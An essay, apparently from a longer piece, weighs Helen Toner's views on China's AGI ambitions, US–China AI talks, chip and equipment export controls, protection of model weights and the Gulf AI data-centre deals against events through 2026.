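| The Bank of China pledged 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years | This is serious commitment | The money covers robotics, new materials and much else, and Stargate, an American data centre project, aimed to spend far more per year |

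They also disagreed about why nobody in China had built a cluster of 100,000 AI chips. The believer blamed American export controls. The sceptic replied that China had added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but had scattered them across small sites because no investor believed in AGI enough to put them in one place.

ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, and Toner agreed. She saw no evidence that China's leadership was pursuing AGI the way the leading American companies and DeepSeek were. But she didn't think the US government seemed to take AGI very seriously either, and allowed that both governments might have good reasons for this. OpenAI and DeepSeek therefore looked much more like competitors in a race than Washington and Beijing did.

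Later evidence on AI Plus supports Toner. Gong Ke, a Chinese professor, told a Davos panel that in the official AI Plus document "you cannot find any words talking about AGI", according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. The Wire China reports that most influential policy advisers remained unconvinced that AGI was imminent, and that the top leaders had not yet made AGI a national priority.

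The opposing case has become more substantial since her interview. The following month, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that sceptics misunderstand how China organises technology. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and it expects companies such as Alibaba to turn breakthroughs into products at scale. Beijing could therefore pursue AGI without a single giant project of the kind the sceptic looked for. The foundation also quotes Alibaba's chief executive, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Toner had already granted that some companies believed this, so the foundation's case depends on how closely they and the Party work together.

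The companies have kept going. Moonshot, whose chief executive ChinaTalk quoted as calling AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The next month, CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, argued that the push towards AGI will shape US–China rivalry if progress continues at its current pace or speeds up. In the first of the four future phases it describes, both states pursue AGI, and in the second, one of them comes close. This challenges Toner's position more than the chief executives' quotations do, because leaders who weren't AGI-pilled in 2025 could change their minds once they saw the other side getting near. ChinaTalk likewise called its own verdict a snapshot of early 2025, and said that a sudden centralisation of resources, together with a change of tone in public statements, could signal a shift.

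### Talks between the governments

Wiblin couldn't understand why the US and China weren't negotiating about AGI or military AI. Toner agreed there was very little official discussion and gave two kinds of reasons for this.

One concerned AI itself. Governments didn't agree on what AGI was, whether anyone could build it soon, or whom it would hurt. She told ChinaTalk that even the Chinese organisers of a discussion at Chatham House, a London think tank, were divided over whether to focus on superintelligence or on AI development more broadly.

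The other was the state of the relationship. Toner said the two governments were "barely talking at all", and even their few talks often stopped completely, as she recalled happening after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The US usually wants to talk more than China does, and China knows this, so it can demand something in return for resuming talks. American diplomats had also grown sceptical that talking to China achieved much, and Toner gave two examples.

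- **The 2015 hacking deal.** Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that China would stop stealing trade secrets from American companies to benefit its own. By Toner's account, the consensus is that China stopped very briefly and started again within months. Many people who work on AI policy used to work on cybersecurity, so they remember this well.
- **Geneva, 2024.** At the first official talks on AI, the US sent some of its best technical policy people. China sent specialists in handling Americans who knew almost nothing about AI. Toner thought the meeting went neither terribly nor well. She suspected that China might want such talks mainly because they make it look like a great power.

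Her description of governments that barely talked was out of date within a year. In May 2026, the two sides agreed at a summit in Beijing to start a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). CSIS expected that summit to be the first of four meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026. Former officials told Chow that the talks could give the US valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That insight would be useful even if China joined the talks for prestige.

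*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that a few days before Xi visited Washington in September, officials proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. At the end of the visit, the governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

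The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese text simply says "AI". So although the name sounds like the negotiation Wiblin had wanted, it isn't evidence that the two governments now agree about superintelligence, or that either is worried about it.

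Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

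Toner doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the September or November agreements, but one can compare them with the problems she described. The incident channel would be most useful in a crisis, but China has broken off talks in crises before. The Shenzhen understanding looks even harder to enforce than the 2015 deal. A company can sometimes detect a hack and trace it to China, but an outsider has no comparable way to tell whether a Chinese or American officer really weighed a machine's recommendation or just approved it.

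## What to restrict and what to sell: research, chips, model weights and the Gulf states

The US needs China's consent to hold talks, but it can decide alone what to sell and what to keep secret. In 2019 Toner warned against trying to keep AI inside the US. By 2025 the US was using export controls to limit the sale or transfer of advanced chips, and the machines used to make them, to other countries. Toner defended some of these controls, and Wiblin credited CSET with part of the analysis behind them. At first sight this looks like a reversal of her 2019 position.

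### Restricting research

In 2019 Toner told Wiblin and Harris that officials who wanted to keep AI from other countries could try two obvious methods, keeping foreign researchers out or putting export controls on AI itself. Export controls would have a similar effect to keeping researchers out, because American rules treat a foreigner starting work on a controlled technology in a US lab as a "deemed export". The technology is considered exported because it has gone into what Toner called "their foreign brain".

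Toner thought such restrictions made sense only if the technology could be contained and researchers agreed that it should be. Rockets meet both conditions. They are basically missiles, and it's easy to convince the people who build them that North Korea shouldn't have the designs. She thought AI met neither condition, since researchers put almost all their results online, companies gave away the software that others used to build AI systems, and it would be extremely hard to persuade these people that they were working on a military secret. If the government got in their way, the best of them would probably leave. Americans might pick Canada or the UK, while some Chinese and Russian researchers might go home. The US would then have lost people who were developing AI without having contained it.

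Toner's main evidence was the reaction to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in early 2019. The company released only a much smaller version because it feared misuse, and many researchers were outraged despite its explanation. Toner expected a government to handle such a restriction worse. The reaction shows how strongly researchers felt about openness, but it doesn't show that they would leave the country over it, and she gave no example of anyone who had.

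She didn't think everything had to be public. She applauded OpenAI for starting a conversation about when complete openness was wrong, though she doubted that the government should lead it. Her position was similar in 2025, when she told 80,000 Hours that openness was the right starting point, with frontier models as the main exception because people understand them least. She had signed up to the ATOM Project, which calls for better American open-weight models, but she wanted companies to hold back the weights of their best models for perhaps six to 18 months so that they could still withdraw or fix them during that time.

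In the 2019 interview, export controls come up only as a way to restrict AI research, and chips don't come up. Wiblin summed up Toner's message to the commission as "Don't put on export controls and things like that", and she didn't object. A listener could easily have concluded that she opposed export controls on anything to do with AI.

### Light bulbs and lithography machines

In 2025 Toner said she judges any export control by what the other country would do instead. If the US refused to sell China light bulbs, China would buy them elsewhere, and the US would only hurt itself. By contrast, only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto chips, and software for designing chips comes mainly from American companies. Toner called these chokepoints, meaning steps in a supply chain that only one or a few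 suppliers can provide. If the US and its allies withhold them, China struggles to build its own chip industry and keeps depending on American chips.

Applied to research, the same test gives the answer she gave in 2019, since anyone the US shut out could find the papers and code online. CSET's early papers suggest that the centre held both views at about the same time. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified lithography as China's main chokepoint. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, advised the government to control chipmaking equipment tightly and leave general AI software alone. He said that software controls would fail and drive talent away, and cited the anger over GPT-2, much as Toner had seven months earlier. Toner wrote neither paper, but Khan and Flynn both thank her for her help.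 Her 2025 defence of equipment controls therefore applies the old reasoning to equipment instead of research.

Khan's argument was more specific than Toner's summary of it. Companies in the US, Japan and the Netherlands had over 90% of the chipmaking equipment market. Without their most advanced machines, he thought, China's factories would eventually be limited to making chips at the 90-nanometre level, whereas leading AI chips needed 16 nanometres or less. Smaller numbers mean denser, more advanced chips. He expected China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade, or by the end of 2029.

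His proposal covered EUV lithography machines and the next most advanced kind, immersion machines. But China kept buying immersion machines. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, ASML sold most of its immersion systems to China in 2024, because the rules barred only particular Chinese companies from having the advanced ones. Ball (2025) told a House hearing that large gaps in the equipment controls had "meaningfully enabled" China's rapid progress in chipmaking. So this progress does little to refute Khan, who had assumed China would lose access to these machines.

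It does support Toner's complaint that officials had neglected the equipment controls while everyone argued about chips. Her colleagues were asking why the government granted so many licences. McGuire (2025), who had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, testified at the same hearing as Ball that equipment was the most decisive leverage the US had. In the first half of 2026, he said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that the Trump administration hadn't updated these controls, though the Biden administration had done so regularly.

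Critics say equipment controls speed up China's drive for self-reliance. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) argued that broad American controls had "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to stop using US tools. It said that Chinese factories were replacing them with tools from China or third countries, and that American toolmakers were losing money they would otherwise have spent on research.

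Toner's test partly supports this objection. ASML's EUV machines have no substitute, but American and Japanese companies both make the tools for several other steps in chipmaking. If the US alone refuses to sell those tools, a Chinese factory may be able to buy Japanese ones. By her test, then, controls that the US agrees with Japan and the Netherlands are better than those it imposes alone.

Toner also said the equipment controls hadn't antagonised China very much, which surprised Wiblin. She replied that Beijing had assumed since at least 2015 that the US would cut it off, and that American measures against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei had already confirmed this. That may be right about the government, but many individual chip factories went on buying American tools and had little reason to stop until the supply became unreliable.

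### Chips and what counts as winning

In 2020 Flynn advised against broad controls on chips until controls on chipmaking equipment were in place. Otherwise China would have both a reason to make its own chips and the machines to do it. He cited the Chinese supercomputer TaihuLight. When export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, China used locally designed ones, and the machine was soon the fastest in the world. The US nonetheless restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, when China could still buy much of the equipment.

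Toner's view of the chip controls was more mixed. In May 2025 she told a US House hearing that they had been "a huge success", or at least showed signs of becoming one. DeepSeek's chief executive had said compute was his biggest limitation, and the company had trained its famous model on chips it bought before the US tightened the rules in late 2023. By September she was stressing the trade-offs. She said there was very little agreement on what the controls were for, and went through the aims officials had given.

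| Aim | Toner's assessment |
|---|---|
| Limit China's military use of AI | A strange way to do it, since drones and other equipment carry much smaller chips |
| Prevent human rights abuses | Also a poor fit, since recognising faces or speech doesn't take huge clusters of chips |
| Stop China from building very advanced AI | The most sensible aim, and limiting large accumulations of chips is a reasonable way to try |
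| Win a larger share of the chip market | A very different idea, because every sale to China then counts as winning |

Limiting advanced AI was probably an aim from the start. McGuire told CFR that in 2021 and 2022 he and his colleagues had a theory that AI would become far more powerful as developers used more compute, though not all were sure. The bigger change came in 2025, when David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, defined winning as market share. In January 2026 a witness before another House committee also spoke of winning, but he argued against selling China advanced chips in FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026).

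US policy has gone back and forth as well. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It reversed the ban in July and in December agreed to sell China the much more powerful H200. In the first half of 2026 McGuire thought that officials had approved some H200 sales but that none of the chips had shipped. If they did, he expected them to add about as much capacity as China could manufacture in a year. In 2019 Toner criticised the first Trump administration for a similar reversal. It had warned allies that Huawei was a security threat and then suggested that it might bargain over the company in trade talks, which she said made such warnings hard to believe.

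Toner thought the main risk of the chip controls was that they would help Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, by giving them customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia. Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing was already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on its chip industry and struggling, so the extra push makes little difference. Toner called this an empirical question and said she hadn't seen good answers to it. In 2025 China turned down some of the Nvidia chips that Washington was arguing about, which she suspected might be a bargaining position.

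The podcast's host, Sebastian Mallaby, had supported the controls in 2022 but now doubted them. He estimated that Chinese companies were only three to six months behind, and he thought the speed at which people put AI to use could matter more than that gap. McGuire answered that the controls become more painful over time because each new generation of models needs more chips. His argument fits Toner's remark that the early reasoning models were the easiest to copy.

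One compromise is to rent China computing power in data centres that the US controls, instead of selling it the chips. Toner thought "rent, don't sell" was a pretty good argument if the goal was to earn money from Chinese users and still be able to cut off dangerous uses. It makes less sense if the goal is to earn as much as possible or to keep compute from China altogether. Wiblin objected that even allies such as the UK might fear losing access and look for Chinese chips, and Toner agreed that nobody knew how far this would go.

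Chinese companies can already rent computing power from American cloud services. McGuire said that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on one. Mallaby pointed out that a cloud company can't cut off Chinese customers it hasn't recognised, and some of them hide behind front companies. Renting out computing power gives the US control only if someone checks who the customers are.

### Stolen models

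Wiblin asked whether the US was on track to stop China from stealing the weights of its best AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Toner said "No." It is very hard to keep a skilled state's hackers out of any digital system. Her best hope was that China wouldn't bother, because the best open-weight models seemed nearly as good as the best closed ones. China would have more reason to steal weights if American companies' private models pulled further ahead.

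In 2019 Toner thought states could keep a particular model secret. In 2025 she doubted that AI companies could keep their models from China, but she still wanted them to try, because better security could stop North Korea, a terrorist group or a disaffected young person from getting a dangerous model. At the House hearing she suggested that the government share intelligence about threats with the companies, help pay for highly secure data centres, and make it legally easier to vet employees. She added that vetting mustn't turn into hostility towards immigrants.

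Another witness, Benjamin Jensen, described how a company can copy much of a model's ability without its weights, by asking it questions and training its own model on the answers. Better protection for weights wouldn't prevent this. Jensen accused DeepSeek of "straight-up stealing" in this way, though he conceded that the method was at least a legal grey area.

Wiblin argued that the US gains little by training a model first if China can steal it soon afterward. Toner agreed up to a point, but said that a country also needs compute to run a stolen model widely or to develop better ones with it. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of future AI development, China steals a model but makes slower progress with it because it has fewer chips. Toner therefore didn't consider theft a decisive argument against trying to lead, but she thought people should always keep it in mind when they say that the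 US must accept risks to get there first. She went further at her Senate hearing in April 2026, where, according to CSET, she told Senator Josh Hawley that as things stood, the winner of a race would be "the AI". She still wanted American companies to stay ahead, but not if AI ended up "overrunning the entire planet".

### The Gulf deals

In 2025 the Trump administration announced plans for huge data centres in the Gulf. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. A fifth would reportedly go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies at a 5-gigawatt site. G42's share alone would be 100,000 chips a year, half the number in the world's largest AI cluster at the time. Saudi Arabia would get about 1 gigawatt of computing power, starting with 18,000 Nvidia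 chips.

Toner saw a natural trade in this. The US has chips, but building permits are hard to get and the electricity grid is strained. The Gulf states have land, sun and oil. She thought there might be few disadvantages if the sites were entirely under American control, like US military bases in the region. But two problems matter more as the Gulf governments own or use more of the chips themselves. First, these governments have close ties to China, including joint military exercises, which might help China study advanced chips or gain access to them. Second, they are autocracies. Toner said the UAE scored around 18 out of 100 in Freedom House's political freedom ratings. The UAE bans political parties, holds mass trials of dissidents and persecutes their families.

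The Gulf states may not be content with hosting machines that others own. Powers (2026), in *Nvidia in the Gulf*, describes how their sovereign wealth funds invested heavily in Silicon Valley for years and got little technology or industry at home in return. A purely American data centre is the arrangement that worries Toner least, but it could repeat that experience and so may be the one the Gulf states least want.

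OpenAI, a partner in the UAE project, described it as "rooted in democratic values", which Toner thought looked cynical. Free access to ChatGPT might give people in a repressive country more information, but when a journalist asked, an OpenAI executive wouldn't rule out building the UAE's limits on the media into ChatGPT. American AI might also be more democratic than Chinese AI, but Toner didn't see why that would justify giving great power to another autocracy.

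Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the deals in WIRED's *'Sovereign AI' Has Become a New Front in the US-China Tech War*, saying that working with such governments can help them become more liberal. He called this a bet that "engagement is better than containment". Toner's centre, CSET, was more favourable to the deals than she was. Its *U.S. AI Statecraft* suggested that the partnerships could become models for others if they included transparency, accountability and security. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* was more sceptical but said the deals might be good if the unpublished safeguards were strong enough. Toner likewise said that a lot depended on details nobody had settled yet.

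She accepted that the US gains some influence when the world uses its AI, as it does from Hollywood films. But most foreign customers want help fitting a model into their existing computer systems, and that rarely takes hundreds of thousands of chips.

### Would China sell instead?

Companies often defended the Gulf deals by saying that if the US didn't sell, China would. Toner thought this was "totally disconnected" from what China could make. China couldn't meet demand at home, let alone send the UAE hundreds of thousands of chips as good as Nvidia's next generation. She also said that Huawei's recent advanced chips were less of an achievement than they appeared. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the world's most advanced chips, wasn't allowed to make the parts for Huawei, so Huawei ordered them through a front company and then sold the finished chips as its own work.

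The TSMC story is good evidence against taking Huawei's announcements at face value, although it also shows that the controls leaked. It is little help in predicting how many chips China will be able to make. Toner complained that the debate neglected production numbers, but she gave none for China herself. McGuire's estimate that the H200 sales could match a year of Chinese production suggests she was right about the shortage. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook*, which calls for a ban on all such sales, also describes Chinese output as "severely constrained".

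Her reply answers the claim that China could have offered the same deal in 2025. It works less well against the Middle East Institute's *Why US Should Build Data Centers Dubai and Riyadh*, which warned that turning the Gulf states away would leave a vacuum for China to fill. China could fill it gradually, with fewer and weaker chips. CSET's paper also said that time to build these partnerships might be running out as Chinese chips improved.

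In 2026 the greatest danger to the Gulf projects came from Iran. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened the campus of Stargate UAE, the project OpenAI had joined. Toner hadn't listed military attack among the drawbacks, but the comparison with American bases implies it, since bases are also targets.
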